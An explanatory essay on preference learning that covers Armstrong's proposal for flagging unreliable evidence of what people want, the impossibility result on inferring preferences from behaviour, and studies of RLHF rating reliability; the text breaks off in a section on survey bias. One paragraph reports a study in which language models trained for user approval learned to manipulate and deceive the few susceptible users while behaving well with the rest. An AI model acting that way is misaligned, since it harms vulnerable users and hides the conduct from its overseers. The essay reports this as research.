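# Using an explicit theory of human preferences to detect unreliable evidence about what people want

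## The problem: sources of evidence about preferences that stop agreeing

Preference learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to get machines to infer what people want. A chatbot, a shopping agent or a household robot needs to know something about its user's preferences to be useful, but nobody can write those preferences down in full beforehand. The system therefore has to infer them from what the person says, what they choose and, at least in the laboratory, what their brain does at the same time. Each kind of evidence is sometimes misleading. People lie, give the answer they think others expect, or buy things they soon regret. A system that talks with someone every day can also change the answers that person gives.

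One proposed remedy is to give the system an explicit theory of what a preference is, along with explicit assumptions about when each kind of evidence is reliable. An automated procedure could then detect when an assumption has failed and give the affected evidence less weight. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for such a theory in 2018 and sketched one in 2019. No complete system of this kind appears to exist, but there are arguments for building one and a growing number of experiments on its parts.

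### Speech, choice and brain activity

An elicitation channel is a source of evidence about a person's preferences, such as speech. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) shows how speech can fall short even when the speaker is honest. In its example, a traveller tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may then buy a nonrefundable ticket with an enormous layover, which the traveller would have refused but never thought to rule out. The traveller's instruction is a stated preference, meaning what a person says they want. The term also covers survey answers and ratings.

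Much of what chatbots learn about people also comes from stated preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators rate or compare a model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the chatbot to score well on those predictions. Picking the better of two answers is a borderline case because the annotator makes a choice, but that choice usually doesn't affect the annotator, so it is more like a survey answer than a purchase.

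The second source of evidence is what people choose. If a traveller's last ten bookings all had one short stop, and cheaper tickets with longer waits were on sale each time, an observer would infer that the traveller dislikes layovers. This is a revealed preference, which is what a person seems to want, judging by their choices. The inference assumes that the traveller saw the cheaper tickets and deliberately passed them over.

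Shopping in a scanner is the closest thing to an everyday example of brain measurement. *Neural mechanisms of credit card spending* describes a task in which a shopper sees a product for four seconds, then a payment method, then a price, and has four more seconds to decide whether to buy. Activity in the striatum, part of the brain's reward circuitry, predicts a purchase while the product and the price are on the screen, but no longer does by the moment of decision. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, predicts a purchase from the time the price appears. It also correlates with the difference between the price and what the shopper later says they would pay.

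The textbook chapter *Preferences* adds idealized preferences, the ones a person would hold with perfect information and judgment. No channel measures these, so a system that takes them into account has to infer them from speech, choice and brain data using assumptions, which is part of the reason for wanting a theory.

Ellis and Huang compared what people say they want with what they choose under ordinary conditions. In their study, 267 American adults chose between lotteries in thirteen pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would later choose for them. For each person, Ellis and Huang set up two agents on the same language model, giving one the thirteen choices and the other the instructions. Everyone then made thirteen new choices. The agents with past choices predicted 74% of these and the agents with instructions 71%. As few as two past choices were enough to predict as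 well as the instructions did.

A gap of three points is small. The differences between people matter more for a system that has to decide which kind of evidence to trust from each person. About half the participants conveyed their preferences better through choices, a quarter did better in writing, and the remaining quarter did equally well with both. Participants also could not reliably tell which group they belonged to. When Ellis and Huang asked them which agent should act for them, participants did not pick the more accurate one significantly more often than chance.

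People's stated priorities match their ratings of chatbot answers less closely. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that these priorities had, on average, almost no relation to the text features the researchers designed to represent them, although requests about length did track how much weight people gave to length.

### Deception, manipulation and distribution shift

Deception is a familiar failure in which a person knowingly produces evidence that does not match what they want. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong described it as a gap between what people say and what they model in their own heads as the better option, and said it occurs in politics, courts and ordinary social life. People can also deceive through their choices, such as buying a book to be seen with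 it or losing a game on purpose.

Manipulation is influence that changes the evidence, or the preference behind it, in favour of some result. It may come from the AI itself. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to earn approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest, so a developer who looked at average behaviour would have seen little wrong. The result shows that training for user approval can produce manipulation, but because the users were simulated, it does not show how often this happens with real customers.

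Influence can also be unintended. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes experiments in which people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next such conversation. The participants chose immediately afterwards, so the shift might have been temporary, and the researchers followed up with a month-long study with OpenAI to test whether it lasted. Either way, a system that treated the later choice as plain evidence of what the person wanted would partly be measuring the effect of its own conversation. But not every change of mind is a fault in the data. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats preference change as natural and would limit only how far and how fast a system may drive it.

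Distribution shift is a change from the conditions in which somebody tested a channel or an assumption. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, measured a mild case. They used the choices and brain scans of 37 laboratory volunteers, who had decided which crowdfunding projects to support, to forecast the decisions of nearly 3,000 people online. The volunteers' choices forecast the decisions of the online participants who were demographically most like them, but not of those least like them. Activity in the volunteers' nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, forecast the decisions of both groups.

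Not all brain data remain predictive when conditions change. Genevsky and colleagues found that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex predicted individual volunteers' choices trial by trial but failed to forecast what groups would do. A measurement can be good evidence about the person scanned and poor evidence about a market, or the other way round.

Beyond a loss of accuracy, Armstrong worries that people in unfamiliar conditions may not yet have a preference for the channel to pick up. His example in the Future of Life Institute interview is an elected leader who begins to act in authoritarian ways. Citizens have one set of attitudes for tyranny, which they should resist, and another for disappointing election results, which they should put up with until the next vote. This case has features of both. People will answer if asked what they want done, but their answer may depend on which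 comparison came to mind first.

### The town with two kinds of weather

In 2018 Armstrong asked why anyone would expect the methods researchers had suggested for extracting a person's values to measure the same thing, since they have very little in common. Some methods infer people's aims from their behaviour, on the assumption that people are more or less rational. For example, Garry Kasparov played strong chess against the computer Deep Blue, so presumably he wanted to win. Others use the values people state, or signs of regret, surprise or joy. Still others define a person's values as whatever would come out of a long, idealized process of reflection. Brain measurement was not on the list, though Armstrong later suggested that a much better scanner might one day read a person's internal model directly.

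He answered that the sources agree in everyday situations. Someone who regrets an evening will usually complain about it and avoid another like it, so their speech, emotions and later choices all indicate the same preference. He compared this to a town that has only bright sunny days and snowstorms, where air pressure, wind speed, cloud cover and temperature all change together. A resident with any one instrument can always tell the weather, and might never find out that a barometer and a thermometer measure different things.

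Then the weather becomes more varied. During a warm rainstorm, the barometer indicates snow while the thermometer indicates sun. On Armstrong's account, the question of which instrument to believe has no good answer, because neither ever measured "snowstorm". Their readings only correlated with snowstorms while the climate was simple. To choose between the instruments, the residents need an idea of what they were trying to measure. The same holds for preferences in extreme situations, where what people say, what they do and what they regret may all disagree. Asking the person cannot settle the matter in general, because asking is one of the methods in dispute.

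Armstrong expected powerful AI to create such situations, and he pointed out that people want it to. A world without absolute poverty, for example, would be very different from the conditions in which people formed their intuitions about reading others. So improvements in the world could cause the methods to stop agreeing.

Armstrong's second point is that the methods already fail in familiar cases, not only in strange futures. People don't take a defendant's testimony or a candidate's debate answers as a frank account of their values. In 1919 some players on the Chicago White Sox baseball team were trying to lose, so a method that assumed they were playing competently to win would have got their goals backwards. People who pay to watch horror films want to be frightened, so any simple rule that fear marks something unwanted fails.

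People spot these exceptions easily, and mostly spot the same ones. They know that a friend is more likely to be honest in a relaxed private talk than under pressure in public. Armstrong extended his analogy by imagining that the town's two-weather pattern holds only on weekdays, so residents could simply ignore weekend readings. There is no such simple way to tell which evidence about human preferences to ignore. Nobody has written down how people recognize the exceptions as a rule that a machine could apply, and people sometimes disagree about them. For example, Armstrong noted that some economists deny that mental illness exists, so they would count as a choice what a psychiatrist treats as a symptom.

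A reader of Armstrong's later work raised a fair objection to asking for a written rule, pointing out that people recognise cats without being able to explain how, and that machines learned to do it from examples, with no theory of cats. Armstrong granted that similar training might teach a machine how people read one another. It would still leave open the cases where people have no settled preference. Labelling a choice as a mistake also requires an assumption about what the person wanted, whereas someone can check whether a picture shows a cat. Armstrong had co-written a proof that behaviour alone cannot supply that assumption.

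### The proposal in five steps

Another reader asked why the whole question couldn't be left to a group of idealized people deliberating in good conditions. Armstrong replied that outsiders can already describe ways such a process could go wrong, such as social pressure within the group. He added that if people better understood what values are, they might be able to automate the check for such failures. He did not develop this remark into a procedure. Combining it with his other suggestions and later research gives roughly the procedure below, illustrated by a job applicant who tells an AI recruiter that she enjoys weekend shifts.

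1. **Theory.** The designers write down what counts as a preference. Armstrong's candidate for the basic unit is the partial preference, a comparison of two situations along one dimension inside a person's own mental model: seeing a film with a friend rather than alone, everything else being equal. This is a normative assumption, an assumption about what counts as a preference or as an error that observation alone cannot establish. On this theory the applicant's preference is how she herself compares working weekends with having them free.
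2. **Reliability conditions.** For each channel they write rules saying when its evidence may count as evidence of preference. One such rule might accept speech only where the speaker has nothing to gain from a particular answer.
3. **Checker.** An automated procedure applies the theory and the rules to incoming evidence. Here it would find that the applicant wants the job and that her answer could affect whether she gets it.
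4. **Flag.** The checker reports that a channel is probably unreliable in this case. The flag falls on her speech in the interview, and leaves alone her record of the shifts she picked when she was free to pick.
5. **Discounting.** The system gives the flagged evidence less weight, down to none. It does not conclude that she hates weekends. It has learned less from her answer than it would have from the same words to a friend.

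In the closest recent work, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply much of this sequence to the ratings used in RLHF. They state three conditions under which a rating measures a preference: annotators share an understanding of the question, they hold stable views on it, and the rating task does not distort those views. They propose tests, such as repeating or rewording an item, to separate genuine preferences from opinions made up on the spot, faults in the questionnaire, and answers with no opinion behind them. Their advice is to "exclude or downweight" answers of the last kind.

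The choice of which annotators to count can substantially change the majority verdict. In a dataset of harm ratings, filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. This doesn't show that the new verdicts are more accurate, because nobody has an independent record of what the annotators really thought. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

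### Why a lie detector or a test for unusual data would not be enough

In *using lying to detect human values*, Armstrong suggested training an AI to recognise lies about matters of fact and then running it on a large collection of statements about values. This requires a normative assumption of its own, that lying about values resembles lying about facts. Even if that assumption holds, the detector would catch only people who know they are lying, and a commenter on the proposal objected that most people who claim values they plainly lack believe what they are saying.

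People can give misleading evidence about their preferences without lying, as an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI answers and chose the better one. On some trials, the next page showed them the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked for their reasons. Participants did not report 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, though it was factually wrong. Some participants may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. But those who noticed nothing were not lying, so even a perfect lie detector would have accepted their explanations as good evidence.

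A general test for unusual data can also miss unreliable evidence, because it flags only inputs that look unfamiliar compared with past ones. The explanations that Wu collected after undetected swaps were indistinguishable in length and timing from genuine ones. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a chatbot's polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The exchange is a very familiar kind of input, but the ratings conflict with the assumption that a real preference would stay the same from one occasion to the next. A checker needs that assumption in writing before it can detect the conflict.

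The test for unusual data would also flag good evidence. If a man orders his first vegetarian meal after thirty years of steak, that choice is very unusual data, but quite possibly accurate. The test could miss bad evidence too. Good baseball teams lose often, so a few more defeats for the White Sox would hardly stand out in the records. Those defeats are still bad evidence of what the players wanted, because the players had agreed to lose.

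## Why the evidence cannot say by itself which source is wrong

Suppose a canteen customer says every day that she wants fruit for dessert, but always takes cake. A checker has to decide whether to discount her words or her choices. She may want fruit and lose her resolve at the counter, or she may want cake and say "fruit" because it sounds responsible. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that watching her cannot settle the question without further assumptions, even for an observer who already knows what she would say and do in every possible situation.

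### Wants, planners and compatible pairs

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. Most methods assume that people act optimally, or do so with some random error. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer can learn without knowing how rational the person is.

They split the explanation of behaviour into two parts. A reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1, and represents what the person wants. A planner, p, is the process, with all its biases, that turns those wants into behaviour. Feeding R into p produces the policy, π, which lists what the person does in each situation. In symbols, p(R) = π. The observer knows π and has to work back to p and R. Any pair that reproduces π is compatible with the evidence. (An appendix uses the same pairs to define override, an AI's action that puts a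 person where their behaviour serves their own preferences badly.)

The customer's policy is to say "fruit" when asked and to take cake at the counter. One compatible pair combines a wish for fruit with a planner that makes the customer answer honestly but give in when cake is within reach. Another combines a wish for cake with a planner that makes the customer act on that wish at the counter but hide it in conversation.

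Every other reward function is also compatible with the customer's behaviour. Suppose she wants most of all to be cold. A planner that ignores its input and always returns "say fruit, take cake" would still produce exactly the behaviour she shows. The same planner works for any reward function, so behaviour alone rules out no hypothesis about what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

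An AI cannot avoid this problem by acting cautiously. Regret measures how much worse a policy does than the best available one under a given reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann applied a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy the AI follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret. Since the person's behaviour rules out no reward function, that reward function could be her actual one.

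Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. For example, doubling every score doesn't change which dessert the customer likes best. Other ambiguity goes away once the observer has seen the person act in more environments. This kind remains, because the observer in the proof has already seen all of the person's behaviour.

### Why a taste for simple explanations does not help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually choose the simplest, a habit known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. They constructed three degenerate pairs, which fit the behaviour perfectly but explain nothing about it. The table applies these pairs to the customer and adds a sensible explanation and a version of it with both signs reversed.

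| Explanation | What she wants | How she plans | What an AI serving those wants would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner | Nothing: every action scores 0 | Says "fruit" and takes cake regardless | Anything at all |
| Greedy planner | To say "fruit" when asked and take cake at the counter (1 each, all else 0) | Picks the action with the highest immediate score | Keep things exactly as they are |
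| Anti-greedy planner | To avoid saying "fruit" and taking cake (−1 each, all else 0) | Picks the action with the lowest immediate score | Stop her doing either |
| Weak resolve | To eat fruit | Speaks honestly, gives in at the counter | Help her eat fruit |
| Weak resolve, reversed | To eat cake | Plans as if she wanted the opposite, and gives in at the counter | Serve cake |

The degenerate pairs are all short because each adds only a few lines to a program for the customer's policy. For the greedy planner, those lines give a score of 1 to whatever the policy does and then pick the action with the highest score. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant of the shortest possible length.

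The reversed pair works because two minus signs cancel. Define the negative of a planner, −p, as the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The right explanation of a person, whatever it is, therefore has a version with the opposite wants that is only a few characters longer. For the customer, the reversed explanation is that she likes cake, plans as if she liked fruit, and gets cake only because her resolve fails.

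Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If slow programs are penalized, the indifferent planner is still among the simplest explanations by this measure, and so are the other two under a further assumption about what planners take as input. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, because one half of each degenerate pair is already trivial. Requiring both halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three explanations, but it would still allow a mixture, such as an explanation in which the customer is indifferent on odd dates and greedy on even ones.

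Armstrong later remarked that two bits of information would be enough to rule out the three degenerate pairs. But other pairs almost as bad would remain, and excluding all of those too would mean specifying the right answer by hand.

### What is proved and what is argued

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the degenerate pairs are nearly as short as the shortest explanation, and that every explanation has a reversed version of similar length. Both results assume a programming language in which operations such as "pick the highest score" take little code. Without that assumption, someone could design a language in which the right explanation is written as a single character, and there is no settled definition of a reasonable language.

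"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" conjectures, but does not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones. It gives three arguments. First, a sensible explanation has to describe human bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of how people turn preferences into choices has to get such differences right. Second, judgments of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and participants in a study by Slovic and Tversky sometimes changed their minds about which of two choices was rational after hearing an argument. Third, people have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

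A critic found these arguments weak. If a real wish for fruit and a real weakness for cake produced the customer's behaviour, he argued, the shortest program for that behaviour might include both. Each degenerate pair has to contain the policy, so it would contain the true explanation plus a few extra lines, and a search that started from the shortest program would find the true explanation first. Armstrong replied that the sensible pair also specifies how far she falls short of her own wants in every situation, which must make it longer unless somebody can find a simple way to derive that information from her behaviour. The critic answered that this assumed the point in dispute, though he suspected that Armstrong's conclusion was true.

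The critic is right that the conjecture remains open. The reversed pair does not depend on it, but that result has another weakness, because the two explanations are similar in length but not necessarily equal. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so a reversal ten bits longer than the original would be about a thousand times less likely. That might be good enough in practice, but the odds would come entirely from the choice of programming language, and nothing the customer said or did could change them.

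The critic also pointed out that physicists could construct similarly contrived theories of the laws of nature, and that Occam's razor serves them well. Armstrong had addressed a similar comparison in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. A theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts makes the same predictions as Einstein's theory, so an engineer can use either. Two theories of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions about that person, but an AI will act very differently depending on which one it uses. A commenter gave the example of an AI that concludes people drink coffee by mistake and helps them cut down. The AI might equally conclude that people avoid heroin by mistake, since those who try it tend to behave as if they want more.

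### Newer results, and the assumptions they need

Research since then has recovered more, but each advance depends on an assumption about the planner or on labels that someone supplies. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 2022 proof gives conditions under which what an observer learns from experts in several environments carries over to new ones, even if the observer never identifies the full reward function. The environments must differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes. This result helps with the ambiguity that remains when the observer assumes the expert is competent, which more environments can resolve.

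*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the person already knows how to get what they want. It considers people who are still learning, such as a film viewer trying out genres, and shows that what an observer can recover depends on which kind of learner the person is. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero, they can find out which option is best by copying the learner's latest choice, but not how much better it is. For any method of estimating the options' scores, there is some learner of this kind for whom the total error grows in proportion to time.

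The observer can learn more from a person who chooses at random but favours better options in a fixed way. In this model, known as Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its reward), where β measures how reliably the person picks what they prefer. Suppose the canteen customer took cake on 73 days out of 100 and fruit on the rest. If β = 1, the reward she gets from cake is higher by ln(73/27), or about one unit. If β = 2, the gap is half that. If β = −1, the same choices would mean that she prefers fruit by one unit. The model excludes negative values of β, so the direction of the inferred preference still depends on an assumption.

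Other researchers assume less and accept a vaguer answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) replaces the assumption of optimal behaviour with a limit on how far each of several people falls short of it, and keeps every reward function that satisfies all the limits. A checker could use the same approach with limits for speech and choice. If no reward function satisfied them all, at least one limit would have to be wrong, but the checker could not tell which from that result alone.

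Developers who use RLHF have to assume some model of how people form preferences. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) ran human studies to test whether they could get people to express their preferences the way the model assumes. If this works, it can make a previously false assumption true. It also requires a new assumption, that training people this way changes only how they express their preferences and not the preferences themselves.

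### Why more channels do not help by themselves

An observer who talked to the customer would still be judging her by her behaviour, because talking is behaviour too, and her policy already includes everything she would say. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, points out that one of the simplest explanations of anyone is that they are always rational and choose their words only for their effect on the listener. On this explanation, if the customer confesses that she never wanted fruit, she is saying so only for its effect on the observer. Adding the policy of every other human being would not rule the explanation out. An algorithm that used it could process all of psychology and treat it only as a record of what psychologists tend to write.

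Two channels are still better than one if the observer assumes something about how they differ. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. Their preferences are the same in both cases, so any difference between the two must come from bias. For example, people tend to be more impatient in their choices than in their statements. The canteen customer's disagreement between fruit and cake would therefore reveal a bias, but the observer would still have to decide whether it lies in her words or in her choice. Martin suggested that approval is typically less biased, or at least differently biased, and expected the method to still need some explicit labels, though perhaps far fewer.

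Strictly, the theorem covers only behaviour, not what happens inside a person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difference with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat, but her opponent Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. Either she wants the money and trusts the odds, or she wants to charm Bob by letting him win a large pot and takes his confidence as a sign that he will. These opposite motives lead to the same call, but someone who could read the procedure in her head could tell them apart, because she estimates her chances from the cards in one case and from Bob's manner in the other.

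That works only if the reader knows which part of the procedure stands for the cards and which for Bob. A commenter asked Armstrong whether a complete model of the brain would solve the problem, and he later answered that it would not unless someone also supplied the labels. A diagram of connected parts does not show which part holds beliefs and which holds preferences, and an observer can often swap the two labels without contradicting the diagram. Further assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, narrow the options, but these also come from the observer rather than the evidence.

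### Preferences as comparisons in a mental model

Armstrong openly makes a choice of this kind in his 2019 research agenda. His basic unit is the partial preference, a comparison inside a person's own mental model, and he stresses that nothing in the universe compels anyone to accept this definition. The definition avoids the impossibility result because it refers to what goes on in a person's head, so on this theory two people could behave identically in all circumstances and want different things.

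A person has few such comparisons in mind at any moment, so someone has to ask for more. Armstrong would use one-step hypotheticals, which are short questions close to what the person is already thinking about. An example is "If there were one slice of cake and one bowl of fruit left, which would you rather have?" The question would no longer qualify if it followed a half-hour lecture on the dangers of sugar, because the answer might reflect a preference that the lecture had created.

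Each partial preference also has a weight, which measures how strongly the person holds it. Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* works through an example with an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes. Someone asks the robot about the same comparison in several wordings, and its answers vary, so each comparison has an average weight and a spread. If the robot itself wants uncertain comparisons to count for less, the procedure can subtract the spread from the average before adding everything up.

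That option can change the result. Suppose the canteen customer prefers fruit for her health with an average weight of 3 and a spread of 1, and prefers cake for its taste with an average weight of 4 and a spread of 2.5. Cake wins by 4 to 3 on the averages alone, but fruit wins by 2 to 1.5 once each spread is subtracted from its average. The toy model also produced some values Armstrong found odd. The robot had no preference that linked eggs on the conveyor belt to eggs anywhere else, so the procedure filled the gap with a default and gave some positions on the belt a positive value where common sense would give none.

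With a definition in place, an observer could in principle measure the gap between a person's words and their mental model. If the customer says "fruit" but takes cake, her words are unreliable if her model favours cake, and her choice is unreliable if it favours fruit. Her model may also favour fruit for health and cake for taste. In that case, her words and her choice are each accurate evidence about part of what she wants, and discounting either would lose some of that evidence.

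For now the gap can be measured only in principle, because nobody can observe a mental model directly. Armstrong proposed approximating the model using preferences people state in situations where they are likely to be candid, together with what psychologists know about how people think. A commenter on the toy model objected that people make systematic errors in surveys without knowing it, for instance when they try to use one scale for values that differ by several orders of magnitude. An answer to a one-step hypothetical can therefore misrepresent the speaker's own model without any intent to deceive, and a system would need evidence that does not come from questions to detect this.

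### Reasons instead of a list of exceptions

A developer without an explicit theory of human preferences can still list situations known to produce unreliable evidence, such as testimony in court and answers in job interviews. Armstrong objects that the list stops growing when developers can't think of more problems, even though more may remain. The remaining problems are likely to be ones that nobody could foresee, and an AI that has only the list has no guidance for handling them.

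Armstrong proposed attaching a reason to each exception, which he called principled patching. Courtroom testimony is an exception because a defendant has a motive to say something other than what their mental model contains. The same reason applies to a customer who tells a health insurer's app that she eats fruit every day, even if no one thought of insurers when writing the exceptions. Choices can mislead because they reveal only preferences within the model a person was using at the time, so if the customer did not notice the fruit behind the till, her choice of cake is no evidence that she preferred it to fruit. Long reflection can mislead because a person's values may drift along the way. He argued that an AI given such reasons could recognise new cases of the same failures and write its own exceptions.

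He argued this but did not test it. The argument also depends on the theory being right about why each exception exists. A wrong reason would cause errors in many cases, whereas a wrong entry on a list affects only one.

### Could wiser people find the failures themselves?

Some readers doubted that designers need a theory at all, and would have left the question to a simulated group of idealised people. Armstrong objected that outsiders can already name ways for such a group to go wrong. One reader replied that the people inside could name them too, and could quarantine part of the group, watch it from outside for those failures, and correct any they found. On this view, listing possible failures is no objection, because the group would have fixed them already.

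Armstrong called this an almost fully general counterargument, since it hands every problem to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some of the failures himself, and he did not trust other people, even idealised ones, to think of them, or to do so before altering themselves. He did not consider himself special in this respect, so the group would need to include many different people, which would increase the risk of the social pressures he was worried about. Asked in a further comment why now would be a better time to solve the problem, he answered that people understand the pressures on themselves better than those on simulated successors, and agree more with their own values than with whatever the successors might come to value. He would deal with values first and leave technical problems to the successors.

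Another participant suggested a compromise in which people work out a critical set of considerations beforehand and leave the rest to the group. Armstrong agreed, and added that a theory of values is a direct way to settle some of those considerations. This is a concession, because it means a partial theory may be enough to start with. A checker needs only a partial theory, and it cannot wait for an idealised group to finish, because it has to judge evidence from people who are talking to AI systems now.

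### Whether a few labelled examples are enough

Armstrong's 2020 post describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility for how much designers must put into the theory by hand. In the optimistic one, they label a handful of examples, such as that a particular behaviour is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that people often overlook options they have never seen. From these an algorithm learns a rough concept of a preference. It can then use the rest of human writing, because it can treat a psychology paper as information about people and begin to recognise lies, metaphors and exaggerations.

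In the pessimistic case, preferences, beliefs and biases do not form separate groups that labelled examples could identify. Armstrong argues that the anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay, is formally very close to a taste. Hindsight bias looks quite different from both. Some biases would then resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. An algorithm would sort the labelled examples correctly but misclassify cases slightly different from them. More labels would only slightly widen the range of cases it classified correctly. A more intelligent algorithm would not help, because the categories themselves would be badly defined.

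People understand one another easily, but that does not help us choose between the two. Armstrong's explanation is that people share much the same mental machinery for doing this, so they start from the same normative assumptions and agree in ordinary cases. An algorithm could use that machinery too if it could find it in the brain. But the machinery might be as hard to separate from everything else in the brain as preferences are, and the algorithm would need a theory of how people understand minds to extract it.

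Machine learning research offers relevant but inconclusive evidence. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a method that infers rewards from behaviour with any kind of flaw, without a model of how the agent plans. The method needs a dataset in which someone has already matched behaviour to the correct reward, so the labels contain the normative assumptions. The paper also cites a proof by Skalse and Abate that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward function, which is a reason to prefer labels to a guess about how the agent plans.

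Large language models seem to support the optimistic case, since they have been trained on much of the writing that Armstrong hoped a few examples would let an algorithm use. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that these models appear to have learned the meaning of many evaluative words from human text. But we would expect success in familiar cases under either possibility. The two differ in cases far from any labelled example, such as the strange situations that Armstrong expects powerful AI to create, where an algorithm is hard to test because people disagree about the answer.

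### Is there a preference to find?

Charlie Steiner sympathised with Armstrong's project but thought it still sounded too much like a search for something hidden. Steiner argued in a comment that a human being is a collection of atoms and has preferences only under a description that somebody chooses. The preferences that Armstrong's procedure constructs exist in the AI's model of the person, and once the designers have fixed the model and the procedure, there are no further "actual preferences" for the AI to check its answer against. Armstrong largely agreed, and said this was why he spoke of synthesising preferences rather than learning them. He preferred the milder claim that people have no actual *consistent* preferences, so an AI has to look for a good approximation that covers the contradictions.

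If Steiner is right, a flag on the customer's speech can mean that her words depart from what the theory would count as her preference, but not that they depart from the truth about her. Such a flag is still useful, as long as people accept the theory.

Steiner's other criticism, in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, was that Armstrong's scheme has many parts that a human engineer designed and can understand. Image recognition once relied on such parts, but large models with plenty of computing power did better without them. Steiner still doubted that prediction alone would be enough, because human values appear only at a certain level of description, above biology and below population statistics. A system trained purely to predict would tend to move to a more detailed level, where "wanting fruit" is no longer a useful idea. A reader objected that better general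 learning methods would solve this, and that a system which recognised its own uncertainty could simply ask. Steiner answered that the training data does not specify how to extend human judgments to new cases, so somebody has to supply that.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a different way around the theorem, and then give a reason to aim at something other than preferences. To get around the theorem, they use resource rationality, the idea that many human errors are sensible uses of limited time and attention. An observer who assumes this can exclude most of the strange planners, because a planner that always picks the worst option saves no effort. The observer can also give more weight to decisions people make after longer thought. If the customer said "fruit" after some reflection and took the cake in two seconds with a queue behind her, her words would count for more.

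Armstrong and Mindermann considered related ideas and found them extremely difficult to apply. They added that such a theory would have to assume, wrongly, that human goals are roughly those of evolution. Resource rationality can also mislead a checker about deception, because people often think hard before they lie.

The deeper challenge is that preferences may not be basic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe people as first evaluating options by several values, then weighing those values against each other where they can, and only then deciding. Sometimes the weighing fails, so that neither option is better and the two are not equally good. It may fail when the customer weighs health against pleasure. If so, she has no overall preference between fruit and cake for either channel to reveal, and a checker that had to declare one channel wrong would be mistaken. A checker built on partial preferences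 could at least record the comparisons on health and pleasure separately, but Armstrong's procedure then adds them up.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow norms that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on, rather than try to satisfy preferences as such. A canteen's ordering assistant might have a duty to serve what the customer orders, and to mention fruit only if she has asked for reminders. This would avoid many disputes about what she really wants, but the assistant would still have to judge evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a general-purpose system should act as a good assistant, and they say that being helpful involves estimating the goals of the person one is helping. The assistant would have to estimate the customer's goals from what she says and what she takes.

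## When to trust what people say

A canteen assistant that estimates a customer's goals from her words must determine when those words are good evidence. People judge this by instinct, but a checker needs written reliability conditions to make the same judgment.

### From a social instinct to written conditions

The instinct for when to trust what people say seems to draw on at least four things: who is listening, what the speaker gains from each answer, whether the answer has consequences, and whether the speaker has come across the question before. A checker could often establish these from the setting, without knowing what the speaker is thinking.

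There is good evidence that the audience affects how truthfully people answer. *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* (Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau, 2008) reports an experiment that randomly assigned University of Maryland graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web form, then compared some answers with university records. Graduates admitted more unflattering facts, such as poor grades, on the web than to an interviewer, and their answers were more accurate. The automated telephone system fell in between. A user who expects an employer to read a chatbot conversation is not speaking in private, even though the chatbot might seem as private as a web form. The condition for trusting what people say therefore has to concern who they believe is listening.

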